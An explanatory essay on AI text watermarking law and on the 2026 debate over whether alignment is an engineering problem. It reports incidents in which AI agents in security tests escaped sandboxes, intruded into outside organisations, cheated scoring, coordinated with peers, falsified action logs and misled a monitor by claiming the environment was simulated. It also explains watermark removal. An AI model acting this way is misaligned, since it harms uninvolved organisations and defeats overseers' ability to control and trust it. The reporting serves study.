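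2. The program uses this number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the tokens, γ, such as half.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token in the usual way.

The lists change from one token to the next, so no word is always green. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's weight by about 7.4, which has the most effect when several words would fit about equally well. If "grey" is on the red list, "overcast" is on the green list and the model gives each a 50% chance, the bonus raises the chance of "overcast" to 88%. If the model gives a red word a 99.9% chance, as it might for the last word of a book title, that chance only falls to about 99.3%.

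Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. The test is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens and T is the total. A text without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens, and *z* measures how far above that number a text is, in standard deviations. With γ = 0.5, a text with 130 green tokens out of 200 has a *z* of 4.2. Chance alone would produce so many in fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000. A text of 40 tokens with the same share of green ones, 26, has a *z* of only 1.9, which about 3 or 4% of unmarked texts would reach.

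This gives watermarks an advantage over detectors that measure how predictable a text is. Somebody who writes without the key cannot favour green tokens, whatever their vocabulary or native language. The tool's owner can therefore calculate the rate of false positives in advance, and it should be about the same for everybody. The calculation assumes that the tokens are roughly independent, so a well-designed tool counts a repeated phrase only once.

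The watermark is harder to detect in texts that offer few choices of wording. If it raises the share of green tokens to only 57%, as it might in a factual passage, a text needs about 820 tokens to reach a *z* of 4, compared with about 180 at 65%.

### SynthID-Text

The green list makes some words more likely than the model would, which could affect the quality of the writing. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this by holding a tournament between possible words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

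Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%. The program draws two candidates at those odds, getting "grey" twice 36% of the time, "overcast" twice 16% of the time, and one of each 48% of the time. When the candidates differ, the program chooses between them using scores calculated from the key and the preceding words. Those scores favour each word equally often, so the program chooses "grey" in half of the mixed draws. "Grey" therefore appears 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, the same as without the watermark.

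The watermark can still be detected because the winning words tend to have high scores. If every score is either 0 or 1, an unmarked word averages 0.5, while the word chosen in this example averages 0.62. A tool with the key can average the scores over a whole text and check whether the result is suspiciously high. In the full method, more candidates compete over several rounds, which strengthens the signal. If only one word makes sense, every candidate is the same and the tournament has no effect.

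Google DeepMind tested the method in a trial of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, watermarking some and comparing how often users gave each group a thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) notes that the trial found no statistically significant difference, and that people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side in a separate study saw no difference in quality either. A thumbs up is a crude measure of good writing, and most users never give one, but a trial this large would probably have revealed any damage that ordinary users noticed.

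### Signed metadata

A company can also attach a cryptographically signed note to a picture, recording or document. The note can name the AI system and give the time, and anyone who checks the signature can tell whether someone has altered the note. The usual format is C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use to record where an image came from.

A valid signature identifies who signed the metadata, which is more precise than the probability a watermark gives. But the metadata is separate from the picture, so it can be lost, often by accident, when somebody takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format. A watermark is part of the content and is more likely to survive. Ordinary text that people copy and paste has no file to carry metadata, so it can only have a watermark.

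### Watermarks in the sand

Some researchers asked whether anybody could design a watermark that nobody could remove. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, defined a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase without making the content significantly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

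- The attacker can tell whether an answer to a request is a good one.
- The attacker can make changes that often keep an answer good, and such changes can lead from one good answer to a wide range of others.

The attacker does not need the key or access to the model that wrote the text. A detection tool that rarely flags unmarked text must leave most of the possible good answers unflagged, and the proof shows that someone able to judge and change text in these two ways can find one. Zhang and colleagues also removed three published text watermarks with only minor loss of quality. They expect both abilities to become easier to obtain as AI improves, because better models are better at judging and changing content.

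The assumptions are plausible for an essay, because people can write a good one in many ways. They are less plausible for a short factual answer, but such an answer has so few good alternatives that it can hardly carry a watermark. A legal requirement for an unremovable mark would therefore be close to a contradiction, like governments' earlier requests for encrypted messages that only investigators could read.

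But a mark can be useful without being unbreakable. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues does not rule out what they call weak watermarks, which only have to survive particular kinds of change. Many people who pass on AI text have no reason to disguise it, or will not take the trouble. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely but that rewriting every word will, and that it is arguable whether a fully rewritten text is still AI-generated. That argument works better for a student who rewrites an essay personally than for someone who has another program do it. The people with the strongest reason to remove a mark, such as fraudsters and propagandists, are also the ones the public most wants to catch.

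### What Article 50(2) requires

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and gave providers two years to prepare for the duty in Article 50(2) to mark content. Providers are those who put an AI system on the European market or into service there under their own name, wherever they are based. They must ensure that the system's sound, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark and are "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider fails the duty if it marks content but offers no way to detect the mark.

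The technical solution must have four qualities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but they define the qualities as follows:

- *Effective* means that people can use the solution to distinguish the system's output from other content.
- *Reliable* means that it identifies content accurately under normal conditions.
- *Robust* means that it still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
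- *Interoperable* means that different companies' solutions work together.

Providers have to achieve all four only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. According to the guidelines, a provider need not use a solution that nobody has yet developed or put on the market. The state of the art does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. Feasibility does not depend on an individual provider's resources, such as its staff or budget, though the cost of a solution can count in other ways.

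This rule is almost the opposite of the 1970 exhaust limits and closer to the American law of 1965, which gave carmakers little reason to improve on existing technology. Companies must update their marks as the state of the art advances, but a company that invents a better mark may raise the standard it has to meet. Even so, the rule can force companies to use technology they had left unused. The history of OpenAI's tool suggests that text watermarking needed this.

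The article also exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. Under the guidelines, this covers spelling corrections and translations, but summaries and substantial rewriting need a mark. Computer code and very short outputs such as captions are also exempt under them.

### The Code and its 200 tokens

The article does not name a technique or set an error rate. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to fill in the details, and the Commission published it in June 2026. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues say in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) that in most cases no single technique has all four qualities. Companies that sign the code therefore agree to put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in image, video, audio and document files. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it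 is longer than 200 tokens.

The law firm Freshfields says the threshold was a late addition. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the group that wrote this part of the Code, told the news site Euractiv that the threshold was added because watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. She also said, according to the newsletter, that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers before settling on 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Critics had argued that any influence on a model's choice of words must make its writing worse.

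The green-list formula helps explain her answer. For a 40-token text to reach a *z* of 4, 33 of the tokens would have to be green. A company could achieve that only with a large bonus, which would push the model towards words it would not otherwise have produced. In a longer text, a smaller bonus is enough. But the tool can still fail to find the mark in a 200-token text, because at the 57% share of green tokens in the earlier example, *z* is only about 2. The Code acknowledges that watermarks in plain text may be less reliable at this length than in very long texts.

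Its most serious weakness is its lack of accuracy figures. Signatories promise "low error rates" and a high level of reliability, but until recognised benchmarks exist they test their marks by their own internal standards, subject to review by the authorities. Carmakers in 1975 had to meet stated limits in a government test, whereas an AI company can choose the texts, the attacks and the error rate it considers low. This may have been unavoidable at first, since nobody had agreed on a test, but it will make it hard for a regulator to prove that a mark is not good enough.

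Bontcheva and colleagues also considered detection that does not rely on a mark, and concluded that it was not yet mature enough to satisfy the law. That conclusion seems harsh for plain AI prose, which the best detectors now identify well. It is easier to defend given that the law also covers edited text, pictures and sound, and calls for solutions that withstand attacks.

### A four-month delay

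The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but only for systems launched on or after that date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days earlier, gave providers whose systems were already on the market another four months, until 2 December, to adapt "without disrupting the market". The same law delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems for longer, by a year or more.

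The regulation also removed the Commission's power to adopt binding rules if the voluntary Code proved inadequate. According to the regulation's recitals, the Code has limited legal effect, and following it does not create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law. The Commission has nevertheless judged the Code adequate, and signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. Companies that break Article 50(2) risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

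### Anthropic's mark and other companies' compliance

Anthropic announced on 14 August that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text and contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. Anthropic reports that it found no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. It is adding the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit it to one region, so the Act also changes the text Claude writes for users outside Europe, such as American students.

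Anthropic acknowledges that the mark can prove little. With the key, a tool can estimate the likelihood that Claude was involved in writing a text. It cannot show that a person wrote an unmarked text, recognise text from other companies' models, or distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Because Claude chooses every word of a translation, Anthropic marks translations too, although the guidelines do not require this. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English may therefore hand in a marked essay whose ideas and structure are entirely their own.

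It is less clear whether proofreading leaves a watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that human writing could register as watermarked even if Claude had only proofread it. Anthropic said two days later that light corrections usually involve too few words for the watermark to work. Both can be true, since the result depends on the length of the text and how much Claude changed. A school would therefore be unwise to treat a watermark as proof that Claude wrote an essay.

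By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with watermarks, including some released long before August. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain settings.

Other companies have made the same commitment, but it is harder to tell what they have done. The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the Code's section for providers, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In September the list did not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, or Amazon and Inflection, which had both made the White House pledge in 2023. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duty, but the Commission says they must show that their own measures are adequate. A signature does not prove that a company's text contains a watermark, and an outsider generally cannot check without access to that company's tool.

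### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It requires hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, a free detection tool, and an option for users to add a visible label. It does not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved the starting date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European duty. It also requires large online platforms, from January 2027, to look for standard provenance data in what people post and let users see it.

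China went further with labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add visible or audible labels to AI-generated content, including text in many cases, and put hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check that metadata and tell users whether content is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the person posting the content says they used AI, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

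The Chinese approach gives the public more information but requires more work from platforms. Platforms must also decide which unmarked posts look artificial, so false positives become a problem again. Hidden labels must include information about the provider and a reference number for the content, which raises more concern about tracing people than Anthropic's watermark does.

### Who can read the mark

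Article 50 is meant to help ordinary people recognise AI content. Yet the Code lets companies keep their text-watermark tools from the public, because the results may be unreliable or misleading. Companies must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. Anthropic's text tool was still in private preview in early December, open to such organisations and some businesses. Anyone can use its free checker for files.

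The restriction is reasonable as a temporary measure, since people could easily mistake a weak signal for proof. Wide access could also help attackers work out how to remove or imitate a mark. But under the restriction, a university can apply to use the tool, while an accused student probably cannot. The Code does require companies to provide, on request, a signed record of each result, with the time and a digital fingerprint of the text checked. A university that relies on a watermark should at least give the student that record and let an independent expert repeat the test.

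Each company's key works only for its own text, so checking whether any AI wrote an essay may require many tools, and each one adds to the risk of wrongly flagging human writing. If 95 tools each wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000, and their errors were independent, about 9% of human texts would be flagged at least once. If the rate were one in 100,000, about 0.1% would be. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detection tools, either through a shared service or through a public signal that shows which tool to use. An earlier draft of the Code required a publicly readable watermark in images, video and sound, but the final version makes this only one of the options.

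### Whether platforms must show it

Most people will never upload a picture to a detection tool, so they will learn that it is AI-generated only if the website where they see it tells them. According to the Commission's guidelines, a platform that merely distributes other people's content has no duties under Article 50, though the Commission "strongly" encourages it to keep the marks and help users detect them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce risks to elections and public debate, which marks can help them do, but this duty is much vaguer than California's or China's.

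Platforms have some reason not to label AI content. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told POLITICO that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it, according to Uuk's summary, so platforms that earn money from attention could lose income by showing the label. Even so, YouTube had already begun to label AI videos automatically, as Constantin (2026) notes in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. But if a platform removes metadata or hides it in a menu, the AI company can comply fully with the law and viewers still won't know that AI made the content.

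### Open-weight models and unmarked fakes

Software adds watermarks such as the green list and SynthID-Text as it chooses each word of a model's output. A company that runs its own model controls that software. But when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can run the model with their own software, which may not add a watermark.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a complete AI system to mark its output even if the system is free and open-source, and a company that builds a product on somebody else's model must make sure the product does so. But the article does not apply to a model released on its own. The Commission only encourages the model's developer to build in a mark. From January 2027, California will forbid websites that host AI systems from knowingly offering ones that do not add the required disclosures. This is meant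 to close part of the gap, but it does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

Suppose somebody at home runs a downloaded model with their own software, makes a convincing fake recording of a neighbour and posts it on social media. The developer released only a model, so it had no duty to mark the recording. Businesses and other professional users must disclose deepfakes, but the guidelines exempt individuals who make them in a personal capacity, even for social media. The platform only distributed the recording. Therefore, none of the three is responsible under Article 50. Laws on fraud, defamation or privacy may still apply to the person who made it, if the neighbour can identify them.

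If the recording came from a commercial system that should have marked it, the provider may be fined, and the neighbour has a right to complain to the authorities. But without a mark, the neighbour may be unable to tell which company to complain about.

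## Is alignment an engineering problem? The dispute and the incidents of 2024 to 2026

Researchers disagree about whether alignment is an engineering problem, whereas even people who dispute who should have to use a watermark agree that making one is engineering. Some researchers regard alignment as a technical problem that must be solved before companies build much more capable AI. Others think safety depends mainly on who uses AI and which institutions restrain them. In November 2026 a German computer scientist argued that a general solution to alignment is impossible and would not be enough anyway.

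The dispute was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The companies, outside investigators and European officials then had to explain what had gone wrong, and their explanations differed.

### A problem that laws cannot solve for engineers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, considers human extinction a real possibility. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) quotes MIRI's conclusion that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until somebody has solved alignment.

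The argument for this view starts with training, in which developers reward behaviour they can observe. A model could learn to behave well under observation while pursuing some other goal, and the more capable it is, the harder this would be to notice. If it became able to resist correction, its developers might not get a second attempt. A legislature can ban such a system or punish the company that builds it, but it cannot supply a training method that nobody has invented. When Congress demanded cleaner exhaust in 1970, industry researchers had already identified the oxidation catalyst as promising. People who share MIRI's view do not think alignment has an equivalent.

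MIRI's remedy is still political, because engineers cannot halt an industry. MIRI itself has moved from technical research to policy work. So the people most convinced that alignment is a hard technical problem are also asking governments for one of the most drastic measures anyone has proposed.

Many alignment researchers hold the milder view that a technical solution is necessary but not sufficient. They compare it to biological safety, where somebody has to invent laboratories that can contain dangerous viruses, somebody else has to get scientists to use them, and others should ask whether the research is worth doing at all. Inventing the precautions is worthwhile even though some scientists still work without adequate ones. These researchers also reject the charge that they ignore governance, since many of them talk publicly about how competition between companies puts pressure on safety.

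A few go further and expect well-aligned AI to help with the institutional problems too, because a much more capable system could find agreements that people have missed. That could happen, but only if whoever controls the system wants such agreements.

### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. A persuasive email may be an advertisement or part of a fraud, and a model asked to write one usually lacks the context to distinguish the two. Much of the defence therefore has to be outside the model, for example in the filters that check incoming email. Narayanan and Kapoor have since described AI as a "normal technology" whose effects depend on people and institutions.

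Others who emphasise institutions compare AI to nuclear weapons. Engineers have largely solved the alignment problem for warheads, which explode when their owners want them to and not otherwise. Nuclear war remains a danger because of the people and governments that control the warheads. By the same reasoning, alignment would be enough to make AI safe only if its owners were reliably careful and well-meaning, and if interactions among many systems could not cause a disaster. Better alignment could make some risks worse, since an obedient system is more useful to a criminal, and a more useful product brings in money to build the next system.

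These critics also ask who benefits from treating AI safety as a technical problem. The leading companies warn of catastrophe, describe the danger mostly as an alignment problem, and propose to do the alignment work themselves. If they succeed, they could earn enormous sums and become powerful enough to rival the governments that are supposed to regulate them. Researchers have a milder version of the same interest, because people trained to solve well-defined problems tend to prefer them.

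The nuclear comparison is a good argument against relying on alignment alone, but not against working on it. People can worry about deliberate nuclear war rather than accidental explosions partly because engineers spent decades preventing accidents. The claim that companies profit from how they describe the problem is a reason to check what they say, but they could still be right that the problem exists. The claim also doesn't apply to MIRI, which would like to close the industry down.

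### Großmann's argument

Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can guarantee it in general even once it is defined, and that society may still come to harm even if a system meets the definition.

Großmann begins with people who call an AI misaligned because something bad happened. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It would have done exactly what its developers wanted. If transformers later caused serious harm, a definition based on outcomes would make that AI misaligned in retrospect. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time.

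That requires a target chosen in advance, and Großmann finds three difficulties with choosing one. People disagree about what they want, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of it, and their wishes change. AI may itself cause some of the change. If people who talk to AI systems every day come to accept that these systems should make more decisions, the systems will have changed the standard by which people judge them. Großmann calls this "performative target shift".

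Gabriel, working with Geoff Keeling, proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann objects that this only moves the problem from finding the right values to finding a fair process. But that is a considerable improvement, because people know much more about running legislatures and courts, which regularly make binding decisions for people who disagree about values, than about discovering what humanity wants.

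His second claim rests partly on results from the theory of computation. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Some questions about the behaviour of systems powerful enough to run any program are undecidable, which means no procedure can answer them correctly in every case. Researchers have recently extended both kinds of result to alignment.

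These worst-case results do not show that practical assurance is impossible. Although no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, a programmer can easily prove that a program which counts to ten and then exits will stop. Engineers can also choose a design because it is easy to check, or limit what a system can access. Großmann accepts that the results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. But he rules out a general certificate that an AI will behave well in every situation.

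Regulators rarely ask for proof that a product will work in all conceivable conditions. The EPA accepted a 50,000-mile test for catalytic converters. A better objection to relying on tests is that AI models can behave differently when they detect one, as Volkswagen's cars did. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests.

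His point about rare failures is also stronger than the theorems. If each use of a system fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, then

probability of at least one failure in *n* uses = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model fails on average once per 100,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 100,000 uses and above 99.99% after a million. A company with millions of users should therefore expect failures even from a very reliable model. Großmann adds that failures may not be independent, because one faulty system can influence others. Alignment work still helps, since a tenfold cut in the failure rate also cuts the expected number of failures tenfold. The tolerable number of failures depends on how much damage each could do.

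### "Not sufficient" is not "not necessary"

Großmann's last claim is that aligned systems can still do harm together or through their effects on society. In one of his examples, hackers give up on a target because they don't know its software. An AI that refuses to attack anything could still explain the software's structure and help them read its error messages. Each answer is permissible, but together they may give the hackers what they need to get in.

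Großmann also cites an experiment with teams of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. The teams consisted of models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for its models. They achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The result is worrying, but as he acknowledges, neither this experiment nor the similar ones he cites established that the individual agents were already perfectly aligned. The experiments are better evidence that testing agents individually can miss problems than that well-aligned agents behave badly in groups.

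Even if the claim is right, it does not weaken the case for alignment research. A car with excellent brakes can still kill people if its driver is drunk, which is a reason to deal with drunk driving as well as to fit good brakes. Großmann's conclusion is much more moderate than his title. He calls alignment an important form of risk control, to be combined with political and institutional measures, and he worries mainly that waiting for a complete solution will delay precautions people need now.

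That worry does not quite fit MIRI, his example of people who treat alignment as a problem to solve once and for all, because MIRI wants to postpone the AI rather than the precautions. The worry better fits a company that keeps building more capable models while telling the public that its researchers are working on alignment.

### Delegating to an agent

Two further papers from 2026 help to separate the parts of the dispute. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, as Bostrom did. Bostrom mainly asked how a project's sponsor could get what it wanted, whereas LaCroix counts everyone the system affects among the principals. Misalignment, he argues, can arise in three ways:

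- The *objectives* may be wrong. A police force that wants less crime may use software that predicts arrests, which reflect where officers already patrol.
- The *information* may be unequal. People may be unable to see what the system is doing, to judge its abilities before they hand over a task, or to verify afterwards that it did the task properly.
- The *principals* may disagree. A system can serve the company that built it very well and harm people who had no say in it.

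Fixing one does not fix the others, since a perfectly specified goal is little help if nobody can tell whether the system is pursuing it. LaCroix therefore thinks people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to make it so. He concludes that alignment is a problem of governance rather than engineering alone, and he expects it to get harder as systems become more general and affect more people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its goal was narrow and measurable, and few people had reason to dispute it.

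This is a useful way to sort out who has to fix what. LaCroix goes too far, though, when he says that measuring misalignment is impossible in principle for sufficiently complex goals. He reasons that anybody with a reliable measure could have used it to specify the goal properly. But people can count particular violations without a complete definition of good behaviour. For example, they can count how often a model enters a computer without authorisation, a measure that became important in 2026.

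Jha and colleagues, who divided alignment research into work on reliability, social effects and takeover, consider the objection that people disagree about alignment only because they have different values. They reply that almost nobody wants AI to take over. Researchers who give that danger low priority mostly think it implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. If so, evidence about the behavior of capable models could change minds.

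They also criticise the EU's AI Act for mentioning "alignment with human intent" without saying which of these aims an audit should check. An auditor could carefully test a model for demographic bias when the more urgent danger is that it can copy itself to other computers, or the other way round.

### The intrusions of 2026

AI companies test whether their models can break into computers, because they need to know how dangerous a model is before they release it. In a typical exercise, the model has to get into a practice machine and retrieve secret data called a flag. The companies turn off some of the usual safeguards for these tests, since they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to try.

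In July 2026, OpenAI models in such a test broke out of their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. The table compares the OpenAI case with Anthropic's four.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
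|---|---|---|
| How the models reached the internet | They exploited security flaws to get out | Someone had left a connection open by mistake |
| Number of agents | About 1,200 shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack | One at a time |
| Instructions | Solve a security exercise in isolation | Find the flag in a simulation without internet access |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July, and OpenAI traced the activity to its own models on 20 July | Anthropic, in a review that began on 23 July |

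Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that neither of the two affected organisations the company had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

Most of the harm could have been prevented if the models had stopped, the tests had been properly sealed, the companies had watched the models more closely, or someone outside the companies had checked the arrangements beforehand.

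### What the models did

Anthropic's July report called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. Because the prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that verdict and called the behaviour misaligned. It named two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said it believed.

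The new verdict rested on experiments with Claude Mythos 5, which had published harmful software in a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the software from there. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Making the environment look more real had little effect on what it did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

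The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. In July, Anthropic took this as a sign that more advanced models might behave better, but the same model continued attacking in most of the later reruns.

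Großmann's warning about hindsight applies here because Anthropic changed its classification after the event. None of its prompts said which systems were off limits, so one could argue that it invented the standard afterwards. That argument has some force for Opus 4.7. But although the definition of alignment is vague in borderline cases, these cases were not borderline. Nobody needs a theory of human values to know that a test of hacking skills does not entitle a model to attack an uninvolved company. Anthropic also changed the classification because of how the models treated evidence, not because the damage turned out to be worse.

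In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its main account, OpenAI blames its models' conduct from the start and identifies four patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. In the records, agents often noted that their actions were out of bounds. One that Großmann quotes wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Others refused to take part, and some acted to stop the group from copying private data.

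The agents' mistake about the scoring shows why writing a better goal may not be enough. Many had already worked out the flag by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check that, so the attack could not have improved their scores. LaCroix treats an AI's values as the objectives its designers program into it, but these agents were pursuing their own mistaken idea of the objective.

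Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some falsified steps, all on a small scale. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and no sign that Claude was pursuing any goal beyond the task.

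Anthropic's first review found intrusions in six of 141,006 test runs, about one in 23,500. But four of the six were runs of the same exercise, which suggests that the behaviour was rare partly because the circumstances that led to it were rare. When Anthropic recreated such circumstances in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and because in every harmful run the model had expressed the correct belief that something about the situation was fake.

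Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, in a separate case, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which makes it harder to attribute all the incidents to poorly isolated tests.

Together, the cases support the view that there is a real technical problem. Capable models did things their developers did not want, and the models' own output sometimes included an acknowledgment of this. The cases do not show that models are secretly planning to take over, which is what MIRI fears most. The improvement in newer Claude models suggests that training can reduce the problem, though a rate of nearly one in three in the simulation is still high.

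### How the companies had set up the tests

Irregular, an outside firm, built the exercises in which Claude reached the internet. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs during them. Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. It believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

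OpenAI's environment was also supposed to be isolated, but its models got out through previously unknown flaws. METR reports that many of the agents involved also had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Giving a very persistent agent an impossible task and no good way to stop was likely to cause trouble, though OpenAI may not have known which tasks were impossible.

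Both the models and the tests contributed to the intrusions. A better-behaved model would not have used an open connection, and a sealed environment would have contained a model that tried to get out. Engineers normally use several independent protections, and each failure is worth fixing whether or not another protection might have worked.

The distinction matters more for accountability. The term "operational failure" directs attention to a configuration and the contractor that managed it, while "misalignment" directs attention to the product the company sells. Anthropic's first report presented the danger as something other than a matter of alignment, which critics who say that AI companies like to describe every danger that way would not have predicted. A company can find the alignment label convenient when discussing future superintelligence but embarrassing when discussing a recent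 intrusion.

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless post-mortem, in which investigators look for causes without blaming individuals so that staff have no reason to hide mistakes. This is a sensible way to learn from failure, but Anthropic was deciding for itself how much responsibility to accept. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, would require someone else to judge its explanation.

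### What the companies decided

OpenAI already had tools that could have caught its models. It used automatic monitors on the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of the coding agents its staff used, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers can make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less frequent.

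There had been warnings since late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team's repair erased the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the board.

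This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands inside one company. Some employees had seen the behaviour, but those with the authority to stop the tests did not learn of it in time. A more careful model might have made this failure harmless, but training a model cannot fix communication between departments of the company testing it.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists separate lessons for security and for alignment. Its remedies also include rules for staff, who now have clearer instructions on when to raise the alarm, who must respond and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost.

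Anthropic's tests of its own monitors were less reassuring. One monitor, designed to catch sabotage and recklessness after the fact, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning included the claim that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted it. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about half. A company that uses one AI to monitor another therefore has to make sure that the monitor does not simply accept the other model's claims.

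### Who checked from outside

METR had warned about such behaviour before the intrusions became public. According to The Decoder, METR's May 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these, the agents escaped from test environments. But METR could not make any company change its tests.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. They received more than a thousand full transcripts and answered questions about how the agents had found each other, cooperated and justified the attack. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from their report.

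However, it did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's internal investigation and planned remedies. Outsiders could therefore examine what the models had done, which looks like an engineering matter, but only OpenAI examined the governance question of why its staff had missed the warnings and restarted the tests.

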